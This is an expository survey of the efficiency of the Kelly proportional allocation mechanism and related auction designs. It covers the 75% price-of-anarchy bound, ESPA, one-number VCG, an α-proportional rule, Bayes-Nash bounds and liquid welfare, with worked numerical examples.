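Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos had earlier found a price of anarchy of 4/3 in a study of traffic. Suppose drivers can choose between two roads. One takes an hour however many people use it, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If a planner sent half the drivers down each road, the average journey would take 45 minutes, which is the best possible. Selfish choices therefore make the average journey 4/3 as long as it could be, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 when delays rise linearly with traffic.

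With a fraction x on the second road, the average time is (1 − x) + x² hours. This is the same quadratic as x + (1 − x)², the welfare expression in the proof above. Johari and Tsitsiklis noticed that the two bounds matched but left open whether they were connected. They had reason to doubt it, because their bound holds for any concave valuations, while selfish routing can become arbitrarily bad when delays are not linear.

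Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2013), in *The Price of Anarchy of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism Revisited*, found the connection. Their bound uses an increasing curve u and two points x ≤ y on the horizontal axis. A large rectangle has width y and height u(y), and a small one inside it has width x and height u(y) − u(x). Let β be the largest fraction of the large rectangle that the small one can fill, across all curves of the type in question. In both settings, the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − β). For straight lines through the origin, the fraction is largest when x is half of y, which gives β = 1/4 and a bound of 4/3. With a concave curve, u(x) is at least as high as on a straight line from the origin to the curve at y, so β is still at most 1/4 and the bound is still 4/3. Delay curves are usually convex. If delay grows with the tenth power of traffic, the small rectangle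 can fill 72% of the large one, and the bound rises to about 3.5.

Their proof for the auction is also shorter than the original. Fix the weights (1 − x_i) at the equilibrium shares. The equilibrium split then maximises the weighted sum of the valuations, since every active bidder's weighted slope equals p. In particular, it does at least as well on that sum as the efficient split x*, and rearranging this inequality gives

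equilibrium welfare ≥ best welfare − sum of x_i × (U_i(x_i*) − U_i(x_i))

Each positive term in the last sum is the area of a rectangle, so it is at most β times U_i(x_i*), and the sum is at most β times the maximum welfare. With values of 10 and 5, the first bidder's term is 2/3 × (10 − 6.67) = 2.22, slightly below the bound of 2.5.

### Whole networks

On a network, a user needs capacity on every link along a route. Johari and Tsitsiklis let each user bid separately at each link. Each link divides its capacity in proportion to the bids, and the user sends as much traffic as the resulting shares allow.

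This game may have no equilibrium. Suppose all users send traffic over two links in a row, and the second has twice the capacity of the first. The second link can never fill up, so somebody is always paying for more of it than they can use and would gain by paying less. But if all payments there fall to zero, the rule gives nobody any capacity, and no traffic gets through. The paper fixes this by letting users also request an amount of capacity at each link. A link considers the requests only when nobody is paying, and grants them if they fit. An equilibrium then always exists, though the paper proves it unique only when all links have the same capacity and each user has a single route.

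The 75% guarantee also holds at any such equilibrium. The proof extends the tangent step, replacing each user's valuation with a separate linear value for capacity on each link. The network then splits into independent single-link auctions, each of which achieves at least 75% of its maximum total value. The same argument covers firms that bid for several raw materials, provided each firm's profit is a concave function of the amounts it gets.

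In Kelly's version, a user makes one payment for a whole route, but here a user whose traffic crosses ten links submits ten bids. The mechanism therefore loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

### Supply that responds to the price

Links in Kelly's rate-control algorithm have a congestion cost instead of a fixed capacity, and each charges its marginal cost, the cost of carrying a little more traffic. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis studied price-anticipating bidders in this setting, measuring efficiency by the surplus, which is the sum of the valuations minus the congestion cost. They proved that an equilibrium achieves at least 4√2 − 5 of the maximum surplus, a loss of at most about 34%, and that this bound is tight too. The result requires a marginal cost that starts at zero and is convex, meaning its slope never decreases.

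In the worst case, the price climbs steadily to 5.86 as the load grows from 0 to 1, then rises almost vertically. One user values capacity at 10 per unit, and a great many others value it at about 5.86. The load settles at 1, and the large user takes 41% of it. The users' valuations add up to 7.57 and the congestion cost is 2.93, which leaves a surplus of 4.64. This is 66% of the best possible surplus, which is 10 − 2.93 = 7.07.

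The users lose 2.43 out of a total value of 10, which is within the usual 25%, so they are not really behaving any worse than before. Subtracting the congestion cost from both totals makes the same loss a larger fraction of what remains.

The 34% loss also depends on the kink in the price. If the price is proportional to the load, the loss is at most 7/27, or 26%. If it is proportional to a higher power of the load, the bound falls towards 25% as the power grows and the cost curve approaches a fixed capacity.

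### Sellers who also bid

Kuleshov and Vetta (2010), in *On the Efficiency of Markets with Two-Sided Proportional Allocation Mechanisms*, let the suppliers compete as well, using a mechanism that Sebastian Neumayer had proposed. A buyer who bids b demands b/p units at price p, as under the Kelly mechanism. Each supplier can make at most one unit, and a supplier who bids b offers 1 − b/p, so a higher bid means a smaller offer at a given price. The price that balances supply and demand is the sum of all the bids divided by the number of suppliers. If two suppliers bid 1 each and two buyers bid 3 and 1, the price is 6/2 = 3. Each supplier makes 2/3 of a unit, and the buyers get 1 unit and 1/3 of a unit respectively.

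This mechanism is fully efficient when everyone takes the price as given. If participants instead anticipate their own effect on the price, the equilibrium keeps at least 58.87% of the maximum surplus, again assuming that marginal costs are convex and start at zero. The worst case has two suppliers and many buyers. The guarantee rises with more suppliers, to 64% when there are very many of them. It falls with more buyers, because each takes some output away from the buyer who values it most.

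The assumption about costs matters much more here than with a single link. Suppose many suppliers can produce at a constant cost of 9 per unit, one buyer values each unit at 10, and many others value it at just over 9. The price settles near 9, and the buyer who values it at 10 buys only a tenth of the output, since 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9. The other buyers create almost no surplus, because the good costs nearly as much to make as it is worth to them. About 90% of the possible surplus is lost, and the loss grows as the cost approaches 10. Kuleshov and Vetta confirm that no positive guarantee exists for constant marginal costs. Constant unit costs are common in real industries, so the 59% figure does not carry over to markets in general.

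### What the theorem assumes

The 75% guarantee needs concave valuations, so it does not cover telephone calls, or a firm that needs a lot of computing power before it gets any useful output. Correa and colleagues extended the analysis to valuations that curve upwards mildly, requiring that U''(x)/U'(x) never exceed 1/(1 − x). The function x + x²/2 satisfies this condition and x² does not. A unique equilibrium still exists under the condition. If U'' also never exceeds U', the price of anarchy is at most 2.39, so the equilibrium achieves at least 42% of the maximum welfare. The bound grows without limit as valuations approach the limit of the condition. Correa and colleagues did not establish whether these bounds are tight, so the true losses may be smaller.

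The model also has only one round. Johari and Tsitsiklis stress that real users would keep adjusting their bids, and that nobody understood well whether the bids would converge. They are somewhat optimistic because a bidder needs to know only the price, whereas an equilibrium normally requires each player to know what all the others are doing. The bidder can divide its bid by the price to get its share x_i, then check whether U_i'(x_i)(1 − x_i) equals the price.

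Finally, the guarantee requires that budgets not limit bids and that bidders' valuations be common knowledge, or at least stable enough for bids to converge. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) gives the 4/3 result for bidders without budgets. If a bidder values the good at 10 but can spend only 0.1, and its rival values it at 1, the rival bids 0.22 and gets about two thirds of the good, so welfare is 38% of the maximum.

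The first step of the proof fails when valuations are private. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (2014) attributes the 75% result to replacing each valuation with a line that has the same slope at the equilibrium share. A bidder who does not know its rivals' valuations cannot predict its share, so there is no single point at which to take the slope. According to *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources*, equilibria with concave valuations can then be arbitrarily inefficient.

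## Theory of better designs: changing the payment or the share rule

The Kelly mechanism can lose up to 25% of welfare because large bidders, whose own bids raise the price, buy too little. A designer who wants to keep one-number bids can change the rule that sets shares, the rule that sets payments, or both. The analysis of the designs below keeps the other assumptions of the 4/3 theorem: concave valuations, ample budgets and a Nash equilibrium.

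### A discount for the highest bidder

In 2004, Sanghavi and Hajek, in *Optimal Allocation of a Divisible Good to Strategic Buyers*, kept the rule that everyone pays its bid and changed only the shares. With two bidders, a lower bid w_l and a higher bid w_h, the shares are

lower bidder: w_l / (2w_h)  higher bidder: 1 − w_l / (2w_h)

With bids of 6 and 3, the Kelly mechanism gives the lower bidder a third of the good, and this rule gives it a quarter. Under this rule, the higher bidder pays 8 per unit and the lower bidder pays 12. This volume discount offsets part of the price rise that a large bidder causes by bidding more.

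When the good is worth 10 to one bidder and 5 to the other, the equilibrium bids are 2.5 and 1.25. The split is 75/25 instead of the Kelly mechanism's 67/33, welfare rises from 8.33 to 8.75, and the seller earns 3.75 instead of 3.33. The lower bidder gains nothing, since it pays 1.25 for a quarter of the good, which it values at 1.25.

This pair of values is also the worst case, so two bidders always achieve at least 7/8 of the maximum welfare. Sanghavi and Hajek proved that no other rule in their class has a better guarantee for two bidders. In this class, everyone pays its bid, shares depend only on the ratios of the bids, and a bidder's share rises at a diminishing rate as it bids more. With linear valuations, all these rules lead to bids in the same ratio as the values, so the best rule gives the lower bidder the least at each ratio. The lower bidder must get nothing when it bids nothing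 and half when the bids are equal. Because its share rises at a diminishing rate, the curve between those points cannot fall below the straight line joining them, which is w_l/(2w_h).

For more bidders, the share of bidder i is

(w_i / w_max) × ∫₀¹ ∏_{j≠i} (1 − s w_j / w_max) ds

where w_max is the highest bid. The formula has a simple interpretation as a lottery. Each bidder enters with probability w_i/w_max, the seller picks one entrant at random, and a bidder's share is its chance of winning. The guarantee is 87.37% for three bidders and 87.35% for four. Numerical calculations suggest that it falls no further, but Sanghavi and Hajek had no proof. They also point out a side effect of the discount: bidders stand to gain by pooling their money.

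### The same shares with a different payment

Maheswaran and Basar (2006), in *Efficient signal proportional allocation (ESPA) mechanisms*, kept the proportional shares and changed the payment. Write B for the sum of the bids and B₋ᵢ for the sum without bidder i. Bidder i pays

B₋ᵢ × ∫₀^{b_i} g(t + B₋ᵢ) / (t + B₋ᵢ)² dt

where g is an increasing function that the seller chooses. The formula makes more sense in terms of small changes. A slightly higher bid adds B₋ᵢ/B² to the bidder's share and g(B) × B₋ᵢ/B² to its payment, per unit of extra bid. The ratio is g(B), so a little more of the good costs every bidder the same, however large it is. Each active bidder stops where U_i'(x_i) = g(B), and the split is efficient.

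Yang and Hajek (2006), in *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation*, independently discovered the same mechanism and studied its revenue. They considered functions of the form g(u) = u^k. With k = 1 the payment is B₋ᵢ × ln(B/B₋ᵢ), and with k = 2 it is just b_i × B₋ᵢ, the bidder's own bid times the sum of the others. Caragiannis and colleagues call the complexity of the payment rule a crucial drawback of ESPA, which seems too harsh for k = 2.

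k does not affect the split, but it matters a lot to the seller. The table uses the two bidders who value a share x at 12x − 4x² and 8x − 4x².

| Rule | Split | First pays | Second pays | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly mechanism | 60/40 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 2.88 |
| VCG | 75/25 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| ESPA, k = 2 | 75/25 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| ESPA, k = 1 | 75/25 | 2.08 | 1.29 | 3.37 |
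| ESPA, k = 1/2 | 75/25 | 3.00 | 1.39 | 4.39 |
| ESPA, k = 0.1 | 75/25 | 4.14 | 1.48 | 5.61 |

As k shrinks, income approaches 6, the amount price-takers would pay. Yang and Hajek proved a limit on the income that a mechanism can guarantee if it has an efficient equilibrium for every set of well-behaved concave valuations and lets any bidder stay out for free. Such a mechanism always has an efficient equilibrium at which nobody pays noticeably more per unit than a price-taker would. In all the ESPA rows, the first bidder gets three times as much as the second and pays less per unit, so ESPA also relies on a discount for large bidders.

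### Winning by bluffing

The efficiency proof holds only if every bidder faces some competition. In the example with values of 10 and 5, suppose k = 1, the bidder with value 5 bids 10, and the other bids nothing. The bidder with value 10 would have to pay at least 10 per unit for any share, so it has no reason to enter. The bidder with value 5 gets the whole good for free, because its payment is zero when B₋ᵢ is zero. This is a Nash equilibrium with welfare of 5 and no income for the seller. The same equilibrium exists if the lower value is 0.05 instead of 5, so equilibrium welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum.

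Yang and Hajek exclude such cases by assuming that at least two bidders have infinite marginal value for the good when they hold none of it, so both always bid. Maheswaran and Basar instead let the seller place a small bid. If the seller bids 0.1 in the example, the bidder who values the good at 10 bids 9.9 and gets 99% of it, and the rival stays out. Welfare is 9.90, but the seller earns only 0.46, compared with 3.33 under the Kelly mechanism and 5 in a second-price auction. Caragiannis and colleagues list ESPA as fully efficient even at its worst equilibrium, which is true only with one of these safeguards.

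### One-number versions of VCG

VCG requires each bidder to report a whole valuation curve. Johari and Tsitsiklis, and also Yang and Hajek (2007) in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, reduced the report to one number, θ_i. The seller acts as though bidder i valued a share x at θ_i f(x), where f is a fixed concave function such as √x, and runs VCG on these stand-in valuations.

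The stand-ins can produce an efficient split even though they are wrong almost everywhere, because whether a split is efficient depends only on the slopes of the valuations at that split. At the efficient equilibrium, each bidder chooses θ_i so that its stand-in has the same slope as its true valuation at the share it receives. For the two bidders in the table, with f(x) = √x, the reports are 10.39 and 6, which give both stand-ins a slope of 6 at the 75/25 split. The second bidder's stand-in is worth 6 for the whole good and 3 for a quarter, so the first bidder pays the difference, 3. By the same calculation, the second pays 1.39. These are the ESPA payments for k = 1/2, since ESPA is a special case of one-number VCG, as Johari and Tsitsiklis showed.

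An efficient equilibrium always exists, but bluffing can produce inefficient ones. In Johari and Tsitsiklis's example, several identical bidders should share the good equally, but one reports such a high number that the rest give up and it takes everything. Ordinary VCG also has such equilibria. In a second-price auction, for example, a bidder that values the good at 5 can bid 100 while a bidder that values it at 10 bids nothing. But under VCG a bidder can never lose by bidding its true value, so it has little reason to give up. With one-number reports, no bid is best regardless of what the others do.

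The main advantage of one-number VCG appears on networks. The Kelly mechanism's 75% guarantee covers users who bid separately at every link. Yang and Hajek show that the guarantee fails if each user makes a single payment for its whole route, as in Kelly's original scheme. Suppose there are 81 links of capacity 1. Each carries one short flow worth 1 per unit, and a long flow worth 9 per unit crosses all of them. The maximum total value is 81, reached when the short flows fill the links. At equilibrium, the long flow takes 90% of every link and the total value is 16.2, or 20% of the maximum. A short user who pays more reduces the long flow on all 81 links but benefits on only one, so each short user relies on the others to pay. One-number VCG also uses a single number per route, but it is fully efficient if each link has at least two single-link users whose marginal value grows without limit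 as their share approaches zero.

### Charging bidders different prices

Yang, Ma and Lui (2013), in *Price differentiation and control in the Kelly mechanism*, proposed something closer to the original rule. Bidders buy tickets and receive shares in proportion to them, but bidder i pays its own price q_i per ticket. If T is the total number of tickets, the equilibrium condition is

U_i'(x_i) × (1 − x_i) = q_i × T

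The split is efficient when the marginal values U_i' are equal, so the ticket prices must be proportional to 1 − x_i. For a 75/25 split, the large bidder should pay a third as much per ticket as the small one, and both then spend the same amount. ESPA with k = 2 sets these prices because bidder i pays b_i × B₋ᵢ, which makes the price per ticket the sum of the other bids.

A seller can make any split the unique equilibrium, except one that gives everything to a single bidder, by choosing each bidder's ticket price. If the bidders' values are 10 and 5, charging the weaker bidder about 50 times as much per ticket gives the stronger bidder 99% of the good, but the seller earns only about 0.15.

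The right prices depend on valuations that the seller does not know. Ma, Chiu and colleagues, in *Price Differentiation in the Kelly Mechanism*, show that a seller can infer each bidder's marginal value at equilibrium from its share and ticket price. Yang and colleagues use a simpler method, a controller that repeatedly adjusts the ticket prices in response to the shares until the prices are proportional to 1 − x_i. Their proof that the equilibrium is unique assumes fixed ticket prices, so it does not cover a bidder who buys extra tickets now so that the controller will lower its price later.

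### One price and a steeper share rule

In June 2026, Caragiannis and colleagues proposed a mechanism that improves efficiency without charging different bidders different prices. The seller picks a number α between 0 and 1, each bidder submits a bid θ_i, and

x_i = θ_i^(1/α) / (θ_1^(1/α) + ... + θ_n^(1/α))

p = (θ_1^(1/α) + ... + θ_n^(1/α))^α

Bidder i pays p × x_i, where p is the price per unit and x_i is the bidder's share. With α = 1, this is the Kelly mechanism. With α = 1/4, shares are proportional to the fourth power of the bids, so bids of 2 and 1 split the good 16 to 1. The price is then 2.03 per unit, and the bidders pay 1.91 and 0.12. No bidder pays more than its bid.

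The rule uses the stand-in valuations θ_i x^(1−α)/(1 − α), from the family that Yang and Hajek used in their one-number VCG. Everyone pays the same price per unit instead of a VCG charge, and the price is set so that the stand-in demands add up to the whole good. At a price of p, a bid of θ_i counts as a demand for (θ_i/p)^(1/α) units.

A small α makes these demands sensitive to price. If α = 1/4, a 1% price rise cuts the other bidders' demand by 4%, compared with 1% under the Kelly mechanism. A bidder that wants a little more of the good therefore raises the price only a quarter as much in squeezing the others out. The equilibrium condition is

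U_i'(x_i) = p × (1 + α x_i / (1 − x_i))

A bidder with half the good faces a cost 25% above the going price for a little more, instead of 100% above it.

Suppose two bidders have values of 10 and 5, and let x be the first bidder's share. The conditions are 10 = p(1 + x/(4(1 − x))) and 5 = p(1 + (1 − x)/(4x)). Eliminating p gives x² = 2/3, so the shares are 0.816 and 0.184 and the price is 4.73. Welfare is 8.16 + 0.92 = 9.08. The bidders bid 4.50 and 3.10 and pay 3.87 and 0.87.

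| α | Share of bidder worth 10 | Price | Welfare (best is 10) | Guarantee for any concave valuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kelly) | 66.7% | 3.33 | 8.33 | 75.0% |
| 1/2 | 73.2% | 4.23 | 8.66 | 82.8% |
| 1/4 | 81.6% | 4.73 | 9.08 | 88.9% |
| 1/10 | 91.1% | 4.95 | 9.55 | 94.2% |
| 1/100 | 99.0% | 5.00 | 9.95 | 99.2% |

The guarantee in the last column is (1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)². The proof follows the same route as the 75% theorem. Straight lines are again the worst valuations, and if the bidder with the highest marginal value has share x, the fraction of the best welfare kept is at least

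x + (1 − x)² / (1 − (1 − α)x)

This is lowest at x = 1/(1 + √α), which gives the formula. No better guarantee is possible for a given α, because cases with one large bidder and a crowd of small ones come arbitrarily close to it. With α = 1/4, the crowd in the worst case values the good two thirds as much as the large bidder does, compared with half as much under the Kelly mechanism. An equilibrium always exists, and it is unique if valuations are smooth and strictly increasing.

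Caragiannis and colleagues also show that, with linear valuations, the seller's income is at least 1/(1 + α) of its income under VCG. Income under VCG equals the second-highest value. The bidder with that value gets at most half the good, so by the equilibrium condition that value is at most p(1 + α). In the example, the bound is 4, and the seller earns 4.73, compared with 5 under VCG. The same bound holds for two bidders with any concave valuations. For n identical bidders, it improves to (n − 1)/(n − 1 + α). For three or more bidders with different concave valuations, the bound depends on the equilibrium shares and can be weak.

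The seller's income can also exceed VCG's. For the bidders with valuations 12x − 4x² and 8x − 4x², setting α = 1/4 gives a split of about 65/35 and welfare of 8.42, out of a maximum of 8.5. The seller earns 4.61, compared with 3.50 under VCG.

### The jump at α = 0

As α approaches zero, the guarantee approaches 100% and the rule approaches a first-price auction in which the highest bidders share the good equally. But Caragiannis and colleagues say that the first-price auction itself has a price of anarchy of n/2 for n bidders, so it lacks this guarantee.

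In their example, each of the n bidders values a share of 1/n at 1 and gains nothing from a larger share, so the best possible welfare is n. Two bidders bid 1 and the rest bid nothing, for a welfare of 2. But this is not an equilibrium if ties share the good equally, because a third bidder could also bid 1, receive a third of the good, and pay 1/3 for something worth 1 to it.

A modified example does work. Suppose there are ten bidders, and none gets extra value from more than a tenth of the good. That tenth is worth 3 to each of the first two bidders and 2 to each of the other eight. The first two bid 6 per unit, and each pays 3 for half the good. If one of the others matched the bid of 6, it would get a third of the good and pay 2, its full value for the good. Nobody gains by changing its bid. Welfare is 6, while the best possible is 22. With n bidders, the ratio of the best possible welfare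 to the actual welfare is (n + 1)/3. This is smaller than n/2 for large n but still grows without limit, so the jump does occur.

This happens because a first-price auction offers no small shares. Each of the eight excluded bidders would buy a tenth of the good for 0.6, but can only pay 2 for a third of it or get nothing. With any positive α, a bidder can get a small share by bidding slightly less than the leaders. If α = 1/100, a bidder who bids 2% less than a rival gets about 13% as much of the good as the rival does.

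### Why the 2009 theorem does not rule this out

Johari and Tsitsiklis had proved that the Kelly mechanism has the best guarantee in a whole class of one-price mechanisms. In this class, a bid selects a demand curve from a fixed family, and the seller finds the single price at which the demands add up to the supply. The theorem has three conditions:

- The demand curves are smooth, and exactly one price clears the market.
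- At any price, a bidder can demand any amount by choosing the right bid.
- The payoff of a price-anticipating bidder is a concave function of its own bid, for every concave valuation.

Smoothness stops bidders from encoding a whole valuation curve in the digits of one number. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the conditions force shares to be proportional to bids, so the mechanisms in the class differ only in the price. They then proved that every mechanism in the class except Kelly's has a guarantee below 75%.

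The 2026 mechanism drops the third condition. Let s_i = θ_i^(1/α) and let S be the sum of the s_i. The shares are then s_i/S, as under the Kelly mechanism, and the price is S^α. Johari and Tsitsiklis's examples include this price rule for α of 1 or more. The formula (1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)² also holds for these α, and gives 66% for α = 2. Values of α below 1 improve on 75%, but they make the payoff non-concave. If α = 1/4 and the other bidders' s_i add up to 1, raising s_i from 0 to 1 adds 0.59 to the payment, from 1 to 2 adds 0.28, and from 2 to 3 adds 0.18. A bidder who hardly values the good has a payoff close to minus the payment, so the payoff falls more and more slowly as the bid rises and is therefore not concave.

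Johari and Tsitsiklis imposed concavity so that they could find equilibria by checking where the slope of each bidder's payoff is zero. This method works as long as the payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. Caragiannis and colleagues showed that it does, because the benefit of bidding more keeps falling relative to the cost, so the slope is zero at only one bid. Concavity was therefore a convenience for the proof, and dropping it gives up nothing that bidders or sellers would care about.

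It would not help to also let bidders submit any demand curve instead of one number. Johari and Tsitsiklis note that some equilibria are then arbitrarily inefficient if the seller still charges one price. Bidders can use the shape of their curves to support almost any outcome. The gain in the 2026 mechanism comes from a better choice of the fixed family of curves.

### What a single price is worth

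Caragiannis and colleagues argue that a single price matters for fairness and regulation. It also spares the seller from having to police bidders who pool their money to get large-bidder discounts. Under the α-proportional rule, a bidder that splits its s_i among several accounts, or merges accounts, gets the same total share for the same total payment.

ESPA and one-number VCG offer full efficiency, but they charge unequal prices and need safeguards against bluffing, and they may earn the seller very little when one bidder dominates. The α-proportional mechanism with α around 1/4 seems the better compromise for most sellers. It cuts the worst-case efficiency loss from 25% to 11%, and it needs no safeguards because its equilibrium is unique. A much smaller α makes the allocation very sensitive to bidding mistakes, which the efficiency formula leaves out because it assumes equilibrium bids.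 With α = 1/100, a bidder that raises its bid by 1% multiplies its share relative to each rival's by 2.7, so a small mistake can win or lose most of the good.

The improvement is largest when one bidder dominates. When every bidder is small, the Kelly mechanism already loses little efficiency, and a seller may prefer it because bidders know in advance what they will pay. In the α-proportional mechanism, bidders learn their payments only after everyone has bid. This matters most to bidders with fixed budgets, and Caragiannis and colleagues leave open how efficient their mechanism is with such bidders.

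## Theory of private values and budgets

A company bidding for computing time usually has a budget and does not know how urgently its rivals need the machines. The 75% guarantee does not account for budgets or for this uncertainty.

Theorists model private values as independent random draws, one for each bidder. Each bidder knows its own valuation and the probability distributions of the others' valuations. A bidding plan specifies a bid for each valuation the bidder might have. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no bidder can raise its average payoff by changing only its own plan.

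Another way to weaken the assumptions is to let bids keep changing. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, bids may vary from round to round, and may vary together, as long as no bidder would have done better on average with a single fixed bid. Bidders approach this condition if their learning methods do at least as well in the long run as the best fixed bid. A guarantee for these equilibria therefore partly answers Karlin and Ré's complaint that reasonable learners may never settle.

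Shares vary here too, so the tangent argument behind the 75% guarantee fails for these equilibria as it does for private values.

### One well-chosen deviation for each bidder

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, bound equilibrium welfare without using tangents. They choose an alternative bid for each bidder and consider the payoff that bidder would get by switching to it while the others keep their bids. Suppose that, whatever the current bids, these payoffs add up to at least λ times the best possible welfare, minus the seller's income. At an equilibrium no bidder gains by switching, so the actual payoffs add up to at least as much. Welfare is the sum of the payoffs and the seller's income, so equilibrium welfare is at least λ times the best possible.

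For the Kelly mechanism, Syrgkanis and Tardos proved this with λ = 2 − √3, a guarantee of 26.8% that holds for both correlated and Bayes-Nash equilibria. The alternative bid in their proof is random, and its distribution depends on the efficient split, which a bidder cannot work out without knowing its rivals' valuations. The bidder therefore draws imaginary valuations for its rivals from the known probabilities and bids as if they were real.

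Ioannis Caragiannis and Alexandros Voudouris raised the figure to 50% in *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, using a simpler alternative bid, x_i* × B₋ᵢ, which is bidder i's share in the efficient split times the sum of the other bids. If the other bids are fixed, the proof takes four steps.

- The alternative bid wins a share of x_i*/(1 + x_i*), which is at least half of x_i*. A concave valuation makes this worth at least half of U_i(x_i*).
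- It costs x_i* × B₋ᵢ, which is at most x_i* × B, where B is the sum of all the bids.
- Bidder i's equilibrium payoff is therefore at least ½U_i(x_i*) − x_i* × B.
- The efficient shares add up to 1, so all the payoffs together are at least half the best welfare minus B. Adding the payments, which total B, leaves half the best welfare.

When the two bidders' values are 10 and 5, the efficient split gives the whole good to the stronger bidder, so its alternative bid in the proof is 1.11, the same as its rival's. With that bid it would win half the good and get a payoff of 3.89, less than its equilibrium payoff of 4.44. The proof guarantees welfare of at least 5 in this example, and the actual welfare is 8.33.

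When the rivals' bids vary, the bidder bases its alternative bid on their average total. If their actual total is below this average, the bidder gets more than x_i*, and the excess may be worth nothing to it. With probability q, their total is above the average and the bidder gets less than x_i*. The alternative bid is then worth, on average over both cases, at least a fraction 1 − q + q²/2 of U_i(x_i*), and this fraction is never below one half.

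With private values, bidder i also replaces x_i* with its average share in the efficient split, given its own valuation. These averages still add up to 1 across bidders, and because valuations are concave, receiving the average share for certain is worth at least as much as receiving a share that fluctuates around it. The proof needs independent valuations when it adds up the costs, because the rivals' expected bids must not depend on bidder i's own valuation. Caragiannis and Voudouris could not extend the proof to correlated valuations, but they also found no example of a large loss in that case.

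### Between 50% and 75%

The 50% figure may be pessimistic. The worst Bayes-Nash example that Caragiannis and Voudouris knew was the familiar one with fixed bids, which keeps 75%. They also showed that their method cannot prove a bound above 50%, whatever alternative bids it uses. In the limiting case of one bidder worth 10 and a crowd worth 5 each, the payoffs and the crowd's bids each add up to 2.5. The type of inequality used in the proof then requires 2.5 ≥ 10λ − 2.5, so λ is at most one half, although the equilibrium itself keeps 75%. A better bound would have to use more information about equilibria.

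Bidders never randomise at a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. A bidder's expected payoff is strictly concave in its bid, so bidding halfway between two amounts gives a higher expected payoff than tossing a coin between them.

For a wider class of outcomes, welfare can fall below 75% of the best possible. Caragiannis and Voudouris constructed an example with two bidders, each of whom sometimes has a high value and sometimes almost none. The bidders bid substantial amounts only when both values are high, and otherwise bid next to nothing. Neither would gain on average by switching to a fixed bid, and welfare is 71.5% of the best possible. The bidders could not reach this outcome without some coordination, because each bid depends on the other bidder's private value.

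### Several resources at once

George Christodoulou, Alkmini Sgouritsa and Bo Tang showed in *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* that the guarantee no longer holds when bidders with private, concave valuations bid separately for several resources. Their example can be pictured as a network. A long flow crosses 100 links, and its rate is its smallest share on any of them. It is worth 100 at full rate. A short flow uses one randomly chosen link and is worth 10 at full rate. Only the short flow's owner knows which link it uses.

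The long flow's owner has to bid on every link, and bids 0.083 on each, or 8.3 in total. The short flow's owner bids 0.83 on its one link and gets ten elevenths of it. The long flow therefore runs at one eleventh of its full rate on every link, although it is the only flow on the other 99. Each flow is then worth 9.1, so welfare is 18.2 out of a possible 100. With m links and a short flow worth 100/√m at full rate, the fraction of the maximum welfare achieved is 2/(√m + 1), which falls towards zero as m grows.

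Private information causes most of the welfare loss. If the long flow's owner knew which link its rival wanted, it could concentrate its money on that link, win ten elevenths of it, and raise welfare to about 92.

The 50% result still holds, because it covers a single resource. Suppose a rival bids 0.83 in one round out of 100 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.0083. On a single resource, a bidder who bids that average gets everything in 99 rounds, which makes up for the bad one. On 100 links, the high bid falls on a different link each round, so the long flow meets one in every round. Its rate is then about 1%, even though it gets a full share of the other 99 links.

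Christodoulou and colleagues recover the guarantee by requiring valuations to be subadditive, which means that two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values. The long flow's valuation is not subadditive, because either half of its route is worthless without the other. With a single resource, every concave valuation is subadditive, so valuations in the setting of the 50% theorem are both concave and subadditive. With several resources, a valuation can be concave without being subadditive, and the guarantee depends on subadditivity.

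The proof uses another alternative bid. The bidder draws a random sample from the distribution of its rivals' total bids on every resource, and bids its efficient share times the sampled amounts. The sample and the actual bids come from the same distribution, so a sample of 3 against actual bids of 1 is as likely as the reverse. A bidder whose efficient share is the whole resource gets three quarters of it in one case and one quarter in the other. These two portions make up the whole, so by subadditivity their values add up to at least the value of the whole, and their average value is at least half of it. The rest of the proof is as before, and it shows that welfare is at least 50% of the best at every coarse correlated or Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

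This 50% bound is tight. Suppose one bidder values any positive share x short of the whole good at 10 + 0.1x, and the whole good at 20. Another values a share x at 0.1x. Both bid 0.025 at equilibrium, and welfare is 10.1 out of a possible 20, because the first bidder cannot get the whole good while the second bids any positive amount. The example has one resource and no private information. Christodoulou and colleagues also proved that no rule can guarantee more than half of the optimal welfare for subadditive valuations over many resources if shares depend only on the ratios of the bids and each bidder's payment depends only on its own bids.

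Syrgkanis and Tardos had considered auctions run by different sellers. If the goods are not complements, in a slightly stricter sense than subadditivity, their guarantee for a single auction also holds for any number of simultaneous auctions. If the auctions are held one after another and each bidder values only the best item it wins, the method guarantees half as much, or 13.4% for a sequence of Kelly auctions.

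### Liquid welfare

A bidder with a high value and little money gets a small share under any rule that makes bidders pay for what they get. Social welfare can therefore be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum, however good the auction is. Theorists instead use liquid welfare, which caps each bidder's value at its budget. Syrgkanis and Tardos, who call it effective welfare, argue that nobody can expect a low-budget participant to be effective at raising welfare. Liquid welfare is also the most that a seller who knew every value and budget could collect.

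Suppose one bidder values the good at 10 and has a budget of 1, while a second values it at 5 and has plenty of money. The first bidder bids its whole budget. The second maximises 5b/(1 + b) − b by bidding √5 − 1, or about 1.24. The first bidder gets 44.7% of the good and would bid more if it could, since at the margin each extra unit of money would buy about 2.5 units of value. Its share is worth 4.47 to it, but liquid welfare caps this at its budget of 1. The second bidder's share is worth 2.76, so liquid welfare is 3.76. The optimal split gives the first bidder a tenth of the good, which is enough to reach its cap, and the second bidder the rest. Liquid welfare is then 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, of which the equilibrium achieves 68%.

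The ranking reverses under the ordinary measure of welfare, total value to the bidders, which is 7.24 for the equilibrium split and only 5.5 for the split with the highest liquid welfare. Liquid welfare is a reasonable measure of how well an auction responds to what bidders are willing and able to pay, but a poor measure of how much good the resource does.
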